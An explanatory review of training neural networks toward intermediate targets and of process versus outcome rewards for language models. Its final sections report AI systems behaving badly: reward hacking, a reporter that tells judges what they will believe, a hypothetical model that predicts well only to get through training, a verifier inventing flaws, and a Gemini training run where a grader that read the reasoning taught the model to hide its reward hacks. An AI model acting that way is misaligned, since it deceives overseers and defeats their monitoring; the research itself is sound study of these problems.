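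The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. In training runs spanning three orders of magnitude of computing power, it caused a small loss of performance that did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The larger models in the study predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

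Different training runs still produce different parameters, but the list of concepts and the form of the sum stay the same, so people can compare runs in the same terms. However, the sum is computed only after the transformer has run, and two runs could compute the same concept score in different ways. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head. An exact sum also does not guarantee that each name is accurate. They give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender, which would make its description incomplete even though its numerical contribution would be correct.

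### Training with swapped activations

Interchange intervention training makes a chosen group of neurons play a particular causal role without forcing the whole answer through a bottleneck. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, developed it by turning the interchange intervention, until then a test, into a training target. The designer writes an algorithm, chooses one of its variables, V, and assigns V to a group of neurons, Π(V). For a base input b and a source input s, the loss is

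L(swap) = Σ Loss(A(b, V from s), N(b, Π(V) from s)), summed over pairs b, s.

A(b, V from s) is the algorithm's output on input b when its variable V is set to the value it takes on input s. N(b, Π(V) from s) is the network's output on b when Π(V), the neurons assigned to V, are set to the values they take on s. Training can add a loss on the mismatch between these two outputs to the ordinary loss on the answers.

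The earlier XOR network stores "a and b" in a neuron without using it. Its probe loss is therefore zero, but its swap loss is high because swapping the neuron's value never changes the network's answer. A probe loss trains only the weights that produce the neuron's value, while the swap loss also trains the weights between the neuron and the answer. The swap loss can fall to zero only if the answer responds to the swap as the algorithm specifies.

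Geiger and colleagues work through a smaller example, a network that computes "a and b" from two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b
h₂ = 0.05a + 0.50b

The network answers 1 if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The designer wants h₁ to represent a and h₂ to represent b. Suppose h₁ comes from the input (1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1). Then a and b are both 1, so the algorithm answers 1. But the network's sum is only 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so it answers 0.

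The network had been relying on each neuron containing a little of the other input. On the ordinary input (1, 1), the sum is 1.05, and it would not exceed 1 without this leakage. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 (81.25%) gave the same output as the algorithm. One gradient step on the failed swap raised the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly adjusted the output layer. All 32 swaps then matched the algorithm, and the network's answers on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

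A probe would not have detected the change, because a simple threshold on h₁ could already recover a without error before the gradient step. At that point, h₁ was at most 0.05 when a was 0 and at least 0.45 when a was 1.

If the swap loss is zero for all pairs, the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every such swap. This guarantee covers the chosen variable and neurons, but not how the network computes the variable. In one of the study's tasks, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. The algorithm specifies how to use the digits but not how to recognise them.

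The study also tested a task about following instructions in a grid world and one about the logical relation between two sentences. Across the three tasks, interchange intervention training gave better results than either training the network to predict the same variables as extra outputs or adding new training examples. New examples cannot fully replace swaps, because a swap can put a network into a state that no real input produces, such as 0.45 and 0.50 in the small network above.

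The method requires much prior knowledge. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher must supply the causal model. The researcher also needs labels, or a way to compute them, because calculating the right answer after a swap requires the variable's true value for the source input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes, notes that results can depend on which parts of the network the researcher assigns to each variable.

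Some later work takes the causal model from another network instead of a hand-written algorithm. *CAuSE* (2025) uses the method to explain a classifier's decisions in words. It trains the explaining model to copy the classifier's outputs, as ordinary imitation would, and also uses swaps to train that model to respond like the classifier when internal variables change.

### Learning the wiring without step labels

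A designer may know that a task has intermediate steps without knowing what they are. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, address this case with Learned Wiring, or LeWi, which restricts the connections between neurons instead of their contents. Each neuron has a position in a three-dimensional space, and neurons in neighbouring layers connect only if they are close enough. For neurons at positions eᵢ and eⱼ, the method calculates

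s = R² − |eᵢ − eⱼ|²,

where R is a fixed radius. If s is positive, the connection has its ordinary weight multiplied by a factor that increases with s. Otherwise its weight is zero. Gradient descent adjusts the positions and the weights together using only the prediction loss. If a stronger connection would lower the loss, the two neurons move closer together, and if a weaker one would, they move apart.

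Zhou and colleagues tested LeWi on functions they had built from small two-input steps. In one function, a tree, eight inputs combine in pairs, the results combine in pairs again, and so on. The networks saw only inputs and final outputs. The researchers measured the error at training-set sizes from 512 to 32,768 and took the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means that a network learns from fewer examples. Compared with an ordinary fully connected network, LeWi reduced the area by 20% on the tree, 34% on a structure that reuses intermediate results, and 56% on a set of independent modules. The average reduction across 32 randomly generated structures was 27%.

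LeWi performed worse on these structured functions when the researchers prevented it from learning its connections, either by freezing the neurons' positions or by using a fixed random set of connections. The ordinary network did better on a function that combined all eight inputs in a single step, which had no structure to exploit. When the researchers added 24 irrelevant inputs, LeWi outperformed the ordinary network on this function too, probably because it could disconnect them.

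Zhou and colleagues also trained networks whose connections followed the true structure, as a comparison. On the tree, LeWi closed 51% of the gap between the ordinary network and the one with the true structure. The researchers then searched each network for the intended intermediate values and used interchange interventions to test whether the network's output depended on those values. The table shows how closely the outputs agreed with the correct ones, measured as R² and averaged over the values at each level of the tree, for a hidden layer where that level was easy to find.

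| Level of the tree | Hidden layer | Ordinary network | LeWi | True connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (four values) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Second (two values) | 3 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Third (one value) | 4 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

LeWi nearly matched the network with the true connections on the first two levels but barely improved on the ordinary network at the third. Even the true connections gave far from perfect agreement. Part of the shortfall may come from the search for each value, but connections also don't determine what neurons compute, only which ones can exchange information. For example, the two XOR procedures have the same wiring diagram because each computes two intermediate values from a and b and combines them into the answer.

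Different wiring diagrams can also produce the same function, so Zhou and colleagues use the true structure only as a reference and do not expect LeWi to recover it from inputs and outputs.

LeWi also learned from fewer examples on most of 17 simulated control, navigation and manipulation tasks, in which a network had to predict how a system's state would change. It beat the ordinary network on 16 of them. The gains were less consistent for bodies with many joints and for robots handling objects, where each part of the state can depend on many others.

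## Models trained to write out their steps

Written steps are the most direct intermediate target for a language model. The model takes its own output as input, so every step it writes can affect what comes next. However, the loss doesn't require the answer to depend on the steps.

### An automaton that runs on written states

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, found a clear case of models depending on written steps. They trained small transformers on state-tracking tasks with 60 possible states. In the hardest task, the model reads a series of even permutations of five objects and writes the arrangement after each. A transformer that wrote out these states was nearly perfect on long sequences, but the same kind of transformer failed on them without written states.

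The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the network that compute each new state. An early layer encodes the next permutation, and attention heads carry it to the position of the last written state. The last few layers then combine the permutation with that state to produce the next state.

There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of a permutation and a previous state, and exactly 60 lead to each state. If the last layers hold this transition table, a neuron that promotes one state should respond mainly to that state's 60 combinations. Zhang and colleagues compared the 60 combinations that activated each neuron most strongly with the correct ones for each state. They could assign 90% of the neurons in the last layer to a state, using a lenient threshold of 12 matches out of 60, where chance would give one. For about 15% of the neurons, all 60 matched.

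Corrupting the written states gave stronger evidence. The model still predicted the next state almost perfectly when the researchers changed any state except the most recent one, but its accuracy fell to 1.7% when they changed that one. A model that computes each state from the one before should fail this way, because applying the right permutation to a wrong arrangement always gives a wrong result.

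This dependence came from the training data. A model trained on traces with such errors gave the right next state 89.6% of the time even when the previous one was wrong. Using probes, the researchers found the true previous state in its activations. When they stopped the last layer from attending to the position one step earlier, the correct next state disappeared from the activations, but the same change had little effect on a model trained on clean traces. The model trained on flawed traces had apparently learned to recover the state from its own earlier activations, so its next step no longer depended only on what it had written.

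Models also learned to work out states that the training traces left out. In these models, probes could read the next three states at a single position, each in a later layer than the one before. Suppressing the first of these states removed the second, which suggests that the models still computed the unwritten states in order.

A true automaton works on sequences of any length, but the transformer's accuracy fell sharply beyond the lengths it was trained on. After training on sequences of up to 20 permutations, it got 99% right at length 20, 87% at length 22, 24% at length 24 and none at length 30. An LSTM was perfect at all these lengths.

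### Mazes with the wrong search attached

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of a trace matters. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, and the traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. For each cell it adds g, the number of steps from the start, to h, an estimate of the distance left (here, the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal). It explores the cell with the lowest total, moves it to a closed list, puts its free neighbours on the open list, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

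Suppose the start is (1, 3), the goal is (2, 5), and the only free neighbours of the start are (1, 4) and (0, 3). The trace closes the start, then creates (1, 4) with g = 1 and h = 2, and (0, 3) with g = 1 and h = 4. The totals are 3 and 5, so the next valid step is to close (1, 4).

A program can check such a trace exactly. The researchers' validator replays every operation and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, closes a cell that is not on the open list, or ends with a different path from the one the search found.

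The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. They trained on 500,000 mazes, either mazes without loops or grids with randomly placed walls. One version saw only the correct paths, and another saw the correct A* trace before each path. The swapped version saw the trace of an unrelated maze before each correct path. The table shows the percentage of test mazes that each version solved. The last column covers only the version trained on correct traces and shows the percentage of its correct paths that came with a valid trace.

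| Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 97.7 |
| No loops | Long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 92.0 |
| No loops | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | – |
| Random walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 | 85.2 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct traces on mazes without loops, and much better on the other kinds. A second run from different starting weights gave a similar result on mazes with random walls, with 64.9% for correct traces and 86.8% for swapped ones.

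A trace from another maze contains no information about the path, so the swapped version must have worked out the path in its hidden activations. Most of its advantage over the version trained on paths alone therefore did not come from learning to carry out A*. This shows that a model can write out a search without using it, but the version trained on correct traces may still have used its own, because the two may solve mazes in different ways.

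Correct traces may also have been at a disadvantage because they are harder to write. A model that has to fit its trace to the maze has more opportunity to go wrong than one that can write any plausible trace. Across all the test mazes, 31 to 36% of the traces from models trained on correct traces contained malformed text, compared with 4 to 10% from models trained on swapped ones. Some traces reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without giving an answer.

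When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell, then rose again as the swapped share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. In a separate test, accuracy and validity declined on longer searches. A model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 68% of new mazes in that range, and 88% of its correct paths had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16%, and 52% of its correct paths had valid traces.

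The researchers then continued training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at each maze and makes those with correct paths more likely. On random walls, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. The swapped model's accuracy rose from 89% to 98.5%, and it still wrote no valid traces. On mazes without loops, the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces rose from 80% to 90%, and about 98% of its correct paths still had valid traces.

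The results were different for a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops. Training with correct traces worked better than training with swapped traces on all five kinds of test maze, and on four of them swapped traces were worse than none. On mazes with long corridors, the model solved 99.3% after training with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with paths only. After training with correct traces, it also produced a valid trace for every maze without loops that it solved. The researchers consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, but the results are better evidence that a trace's content can matter. The comparison is less controlled, since Qwen may have learned about mazes before fine-tuning.

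### Correct answers from invalid traces

School mathematics is a good second test because each step normally depends on the results of earlier ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems that records which quantities each step requires. All arithmetic is modulo 23.

In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), and each salt marsh has three more manatees than that. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. A valid trace goes through five steps:

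1. Ilea per manatee: 18
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which is 16 modulo 23
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which is 14 modulo 23

The checker tests the arithmetic and whether each step uses the right quantities. It would reject a trace that added the number of *manatees* to the ilea in step 4, even though that number is also 21 and the sum would still be 16.

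Puduppully and colleagues trained transformers with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. The model trained on correct traces produced invalid traces for 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Of the invalid traces at 23 operations, 51% had no errors of form or arithmetic, so a reader could have found the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

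In many of these cases, the model's answer could still have depended on the written steps, because following the flawed steps exactly would also give the right answer. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces, and the checker flagged 377 of those traces because a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of the 377, the error did not change the value, as in the manatee example. In another 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In the remaining 24, the wrong value either led to the right answer by coincidence or was not used again. Modular arithmetic makes such lucky errors common, and a program that always answers 0 is right about 15% of the time.

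Other traces are harder to explain in this way. In one, a step named a quantity whose value was 13 but multiplied by 0, which was the value of the quantity it should have named and which the trace had never calculated. The model may have worked out the 0 internally, or it may have guessed a common number. Puduppully and colleagues state that they measured only whether traces were valid, not whether the traces faithfully record the model's computation.

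### When the content of a trace matters

The same study also trained models on swapped traces, on no traces, and on traces with a scrambled beginning. The scrambled traces contained all the words, names and numbers of the first few sentences in random order, followed by the remaining sentences intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
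|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Unlike in the mazes, swapped traces were no better than none. The model trained on them averaged as high as 81.7% only because most of the test problems were short. It solved every problem with four operations but only 57% of those with nine. On the hardest problems, where correct traces helped a lot, it did little better than always answering 0.

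The scrambled traces show that a trace can help the model without being a valid derivation. With 30% of sentences scrambled, the model never wrote a trace that passed the checker, but at 15 operations it was right three times as often as the model without traces. With 10% scrambled, it matched the model with correct traces at every length. The scrambled text still contained the names and values that later steps needed, whereas a swapped trace contained names and values from another problem.

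Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies got different results because their tasks required different amounts of serial computation. The unfamiliar mazes had new layouts but were the same size, whereas the harder word problems needed a longer chain of steps. A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row within its layers, so for longer computations it has to write down intermediate results and use them. Consistent with this, the accuracy of the models without useful traces fell steadily as the problems got longer.

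It doesn't explain why swapped traces helped so much in the mazes. They may have helped because A* traces can run to thousands of tokens, which gives the network many extra positions in which to compute. Earlier experiments that Puduppully and colleagues cite found that meaningless filler tokens could nearly replace written steps on a task whose parts can run in parallel, but not on serial tasks. Nobody has tested whether the swapped maze traces work this way.

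Even valid traces can give a misleading impression of how a model works. Models trained on iGSM normally calculate only the quantities a question needs. The benchmark's creators took this as evidence of planning, but the training traces also contain only those quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the traces it wrote for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on the usual traces.

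They also kept the text of each problem but changed the question, which had always asked for the last quantity in the chain. If the manatee problem asked for salivary glands instead, the model would no longer need the total number of organs. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in problems with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. So the model was partly following a habitual route to the end of the chain, which looks the same as selecting what it needs when the question asks for the last quantity.

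### The path-star task

Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens during training. This makes the steps easier to learn in the automaton and mathematics tasks, because each step follows from the input and the steps before it. But in the path-star task, a path-finding task on which NextLat did well, teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to choose the right arm.

Here is a small graph with two arms:

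4 → 7 → 2 → 9
4 → 1 → 8 → 5

The model reads the six edges in random order, along with the start (4) and the goal (9). It must write the path 4, 7, 2, 9. The table shows how it can predict each node during training.

| Node to predict | Correct nodes already supplied | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Trace the path back from 9 to 2 to 7 |
| 2 | 4, 7 | Follow the only edge out of 7 |
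| 9 | 4, 7, 2 | Copy the goal, or follow the only edge out of 2 |

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls the shortcut of following the next edge the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned the shortcut, only the label for the first node after the start still trains it to trace the path back from the goal. That label gives almost no credit for a partly correct trace, because one wrong link leads to an arbitrary node. The model faces much the same problem as a network that has to find all the secret bits of a parity at once.

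Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent type of network, on 200,000 graphs. The models fitted the training data, but on new graphs of the same shape they chose the right arm no more often than chance, which is half the time with two arms and a fifth with five. The researchers then supplied a random first node. In most settings the models followed that node's arm to its end nearly every time, even when it did not lead to the goal.

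On a fixed set of graphs, a model can fit the training data equally well by memorising the first node of each path or by tracing the path. The two solutions differ only on new graphs. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) removed this ambiguity by generating new graphs throughout training. Standard models still failed on graphs with only two arms of five nodes each, counting the shared start. Tracing would have lowered their loss, so they failed because training did not find that solution.

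### Targets that make the choice learnable

The simplest fix is to reverse the path. If the model has to write 9, 2, 7, 4, starting from the goal, each next node is the only possible predecessor of the one just written, so the model no longer faces the difficult choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even models trained from random weights could then solve the task. Whether a set of nodes is a good target therefore depends on their order.

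They also tried replacing the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless placeholder during training, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. This removes the shortcut, but in most cases the models could no longer fit even the training data. They succeeded on some of the easier graphs, and in the example the researchers tracked, they learned the nodes near the goal first. *Masked diffusion* models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order, behave similarly. According to *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), these models solved graphs with five arms almost perfectly, but only reverse order gave them a robust learning signal. Models that didn't find that order early in training could end up guessing forwards instead.

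A model can also keep the normal order and predict more than one token at a time. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added an extra output that predicts the token after next. With half a million training examples, this raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two arms of five nodes. The extra output was not needed after training.

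Their analysis of a simplified two-layer transformer explains why. With arms of only three nodes, such as 4 → 7 → 9, the network can solve the task in two steps. The first layer looks up the goal, 9, and the second finds the edge that ends in 9 and returns the node before it, 7. Huang and colleagues proved that the network can represent this solution, but that ordinary training initially pushes the first layer away from it. The target is 7, and the position that holds the goal never contains 7, so the gradient reduces the first layer's attention to that position. The extra output has 9 as its target, so training on it directly strengthens the first layer's attention to the goal. Once the first layer finds the goal, the second can learn to match the edge. The proof assumes the two layers are trained one after the other with some weights fixed, so it describes the mechanism in an idealised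 case.

Predicting several tokens helps for reasons beyond removing the shortcut. Huang and colleagues also used trees that branch at every node along the path, so the model can't just follow the only outgoing edge. On these trees, next-token prediction improved with more data, but predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. Predicting seven tokens ahead also raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

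Frydenlund argues that models need easier versions of the hard choice, and that they can learn it even while the shortcut remains available. In one experiment, the goal in the question could be any node on the arm instead of only the last one. In the small graph, the goal might be 2, so the model has to trace back only one edge to find 7. Training on such questions, with ordinary next-token prediction and teacher forcing, let models solve small graphs. So did mixing arms of different lengths, hiding some of the earlier nodes, training on certain branching trees, and ranking the future nodes of the path above all others.

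These repairs challenge Bachmann and Nagarajan's broader suggestion that next-token prediction may be unsuitable for tasks that require planning. Models can learn the path-star task through standard training if the examples break it into smaller parts. But every method Frydenlund tried became less reliable as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm.

Frydenlund also had models write additional steps before the path. One kind of trace listed the first and last node of every arm, which would identify the arm to choose. Only four of 80 runs learned the task. The models could find the first and last nodes and put either set in order, but they could not match the first node of an arm with its last. The trace left out the nodes in between, so the model still had to learn to follow each arm, the hardest part of the task, without intermediate targets.

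## Rewarding steps and rewarding answers in large language models

A program can check every step of a maze search or an artificial word problem. Most of the work people give large language models has no such checker, so people or other models have to judge it, and they see only part of what happened. A model trained on their judgements may learn to report what is true or what the judge will believe, since both can earn the same score.

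### True answers and believable answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they rate highest. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so that information should be somewhere in its activations. The designers therefore add an extra head, the reporter, which reads the activations and answers questions about the diamond.

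They can train the reporter only on situations that people understand well enough to label. Two reporters fit those labels. A *direct translator* reports the predictor's information in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Still there | Still there | Yes |
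| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | Gone | Still there | No |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which training can't include. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces them. More labels from the same people would then favour the human simulator further.

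Christiano and colleagues look for counterexamples to training methods and do not estimate which reporter gradient descent would find. Designers could try to change the inductive bias by rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's activations, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But in *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, describes a reporter that defeats this method. It uses the activations as random numbers to pick among stories consistent with the video, so its answers vary without being more truthful.

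Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a similar ambiguity for a whole language model. They list nine internal structures that might underlie good next-token prediction. They set aside four, including a loose collection of heuristics, because they doubt these could reach human-level performance. Two of the other five only predict. One has a fixed idea of where its data come from, and the other weighs many hypotheses about the source. Two more are agents that pursue accuracy as a goal, and one of these might accept a bad prediction now to make later ones easier. The last is an agent that has an unrelated goal and predicts well only to get through training.

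The loss may not distinguish these structures, so Hubinger and colleagues rely on inductive bias. They argue that training is more likely to produce the last kind of agent when the intended goal is complicated and some other long-term goal is much simpler. They think the danger is smaller for prediction than for other training targets because prediction is a simple goal. This argument is theoretical, with no measurements to support it. They expect that only looking inside models will answer the narrower question of how a model turns the information it has into predictions.

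### The argument for supervising steps

If a judge can't tell a true answer from a believable one, it may help to supervise how the system reaches its answer. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), who worked at Ought, an organisation building an AI research assistant, made this case in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. Their process-based system divides a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and people supervise each one. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, the system might search for papers, check whether each one reports a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that don't, and combine the rest.

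They give two reasons for working this way. First, many important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects thirty years ahead, have no outcome available in time to train on. Second, where success can be measured, a capable system may find ways to raise the measure that its designers never wanted, such as interfering with a sensor. A system built from steps that people understand has less room to do this.

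Dividing a network into named parts is not enough to make its computation interpretable. Stuhlmüller and Byun point to MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning. Its dynamics network looks like a world model, but training adjusts all the components together to increase reward and keep them consistent with one another. The dynamics network therefore doesn't have to represent the game in a way people could interpret.

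Their proposal also limits how much unreadable computation happens between the steps. This resembles a concept bottleneck, because the answer has to pass through something people can inspect. Most later experiments dropped this restriction. They trained one large model and scored the steps it wrote, without constraining its hidden activations.

There are several objections to rewarding steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system on any single measure, though its parts then lose their meaning. End-to-end systems had already outperformed structured ones in vision and language. A commenter on their post at Ought thought limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome. The diamond problem also returns at a smaller scale, because a judge can be misled about steps as well as answers. A written step may look right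 but be wrong, or be right but have nothing to do with the answer.

### Step labels in mathematics, 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems later used to test hidden reasoning. They measured answer error, the share of problems with a wrong final answer, separately from reasoning error, the share of solutions with a right answer in which human annotators found a faulty step.

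A 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human solutions had an answer error of 22.3%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone had 23.5%. By this measure, a label of a few tokens per problem did nearly as well as a complete worked solution. But the reasoning error was 11.4% for imitation and 19.8% for training on answers alone, a difference that can't be seen from the answers.

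The researchers also trained reward models, networks that learn to score solutions, and used them to choose among many attempts or to guide reinforcement learning. The lowest answer error was 12.7%, and the lowest reasoning error was 3.4%. Feedback on steps could produce a low reasoning error, but a reward model trained only on final answers also reduced it substantially. That model's scores agreed better with human labels for the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on, perhaps because recognising a sound step is easier than internally solving the whole problem.

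*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model derived from GPT-4. A process reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. For each test problem, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions and kept the one with the highest score.

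The answer error was 21.8% with this process reward model, 27.6% with a reward model trained on final answers, and 30.4% when the most common answer was chosen. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment with matched data, in which the large process reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Training on step labels still worked better. One reason is that an answer label marks a solution as good even when faulty reasoning happened to reach the right answer.

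Lightman and colleagues scored the selected solutions by their final answers, so they did not measure reasoning error as Uesato and colleagues did. They also deliberately did not use the judge to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result is about how to train a good judge, not about what happens to a model trained against it. Such a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### The turn to answer-only rewards

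In the influential *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a large pretrained model by reinforcement learning without step rewards. Simple rules determined the reward by checking whether mathematics answers matched the reference answers, programs passed their tests, and the model put its reasoning in the right place. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

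The DeepSeek researchers listed process rewards among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether a step is correct. Human labels didn't scale, and automatic ones weren't good enough. Using a learned reward model also created opportunities for reward hacking, where the model being trained raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. They still thought such reward models were useful for ranking finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had done.

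The first version of the model, rewarded only for its answers, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released version, the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and a small reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) says it is common practice to fine-tune on long step traces as a preliminary task, then apply reinforcement learning with answers that a program can verify. The paper also cites work in which reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than fine-tuning on worked solutions did, though other researchers found the transfer uneven.

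Later experiments traced some of the trouble with step rewards to how training combines them. Reinforcement learning normally adds them up, so a model can gain by writing more steps that score well. *Stop Summation* (Jie Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest score instead. If a solution has steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding two empty but harmless steps at 0.9 each raises the sum from 2.0 to 3.8 but leaves the minimum at 0.2. In the experiments, training on sums collapsed almost at once, while training on the minimum reached about the same accuracy as training with verified answers in 30% as many training steps. The best model used step rewards together with verified answers for a tenth of the problems.

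Step rewards can therefore make learning faster, but so far the gain depends on careful design and is largest when training also uses some correct answers. Jia and colleagues prove that outcome rewards can be nearly as good, but their proof's main condition becomes very hard to meet for models that write token by token.

A process reward model can also end up judging outcomes instead of steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that some of these models often gave their lowest score to the final answer, as if they were checking the result and not the derivation. The usual test encourages this because it measures only whether the highest-scoring solution has the right answer. On hard problems, a right answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning, since the share of right answers with a faulty derivation grew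 with difficulty, from about 5% on GSM8K to more than 40% on the hardest competition problems.

A proof has no final answer to check against a reference, so training a model to write proofs requires supervising the steps. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and scores it, then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first they rewarded the verifier for matching human scores, which it could do by giving a flawed proof the right low score and inventing the flaws. They then added a second verifier to check whether the listed flaws were real. The rated quality of the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before. The added target favored verifiers that explained their scores better, among verifiers that would have earned almost the same reward under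 the original target.

### Graders that read the reasoning

Developers also use written reasoning to monitor models for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that this can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Process supervision and monitoring can conflict, because a reward for good-looking reasoning may teach a model either to reason well or to leave out whatever the grader dislikes.

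Google found signs of the second effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model, according to the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During this run, in which the grader could see the model's reasoning, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout.

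The comparison run provides good evidence that letting the grader see the text caused the change. This is also an unusually clear case of a training signal changing a model's writing without improving its behavior. The run did not test careful step-by-step grading by people, and a better grader might have caught more of the hacks.

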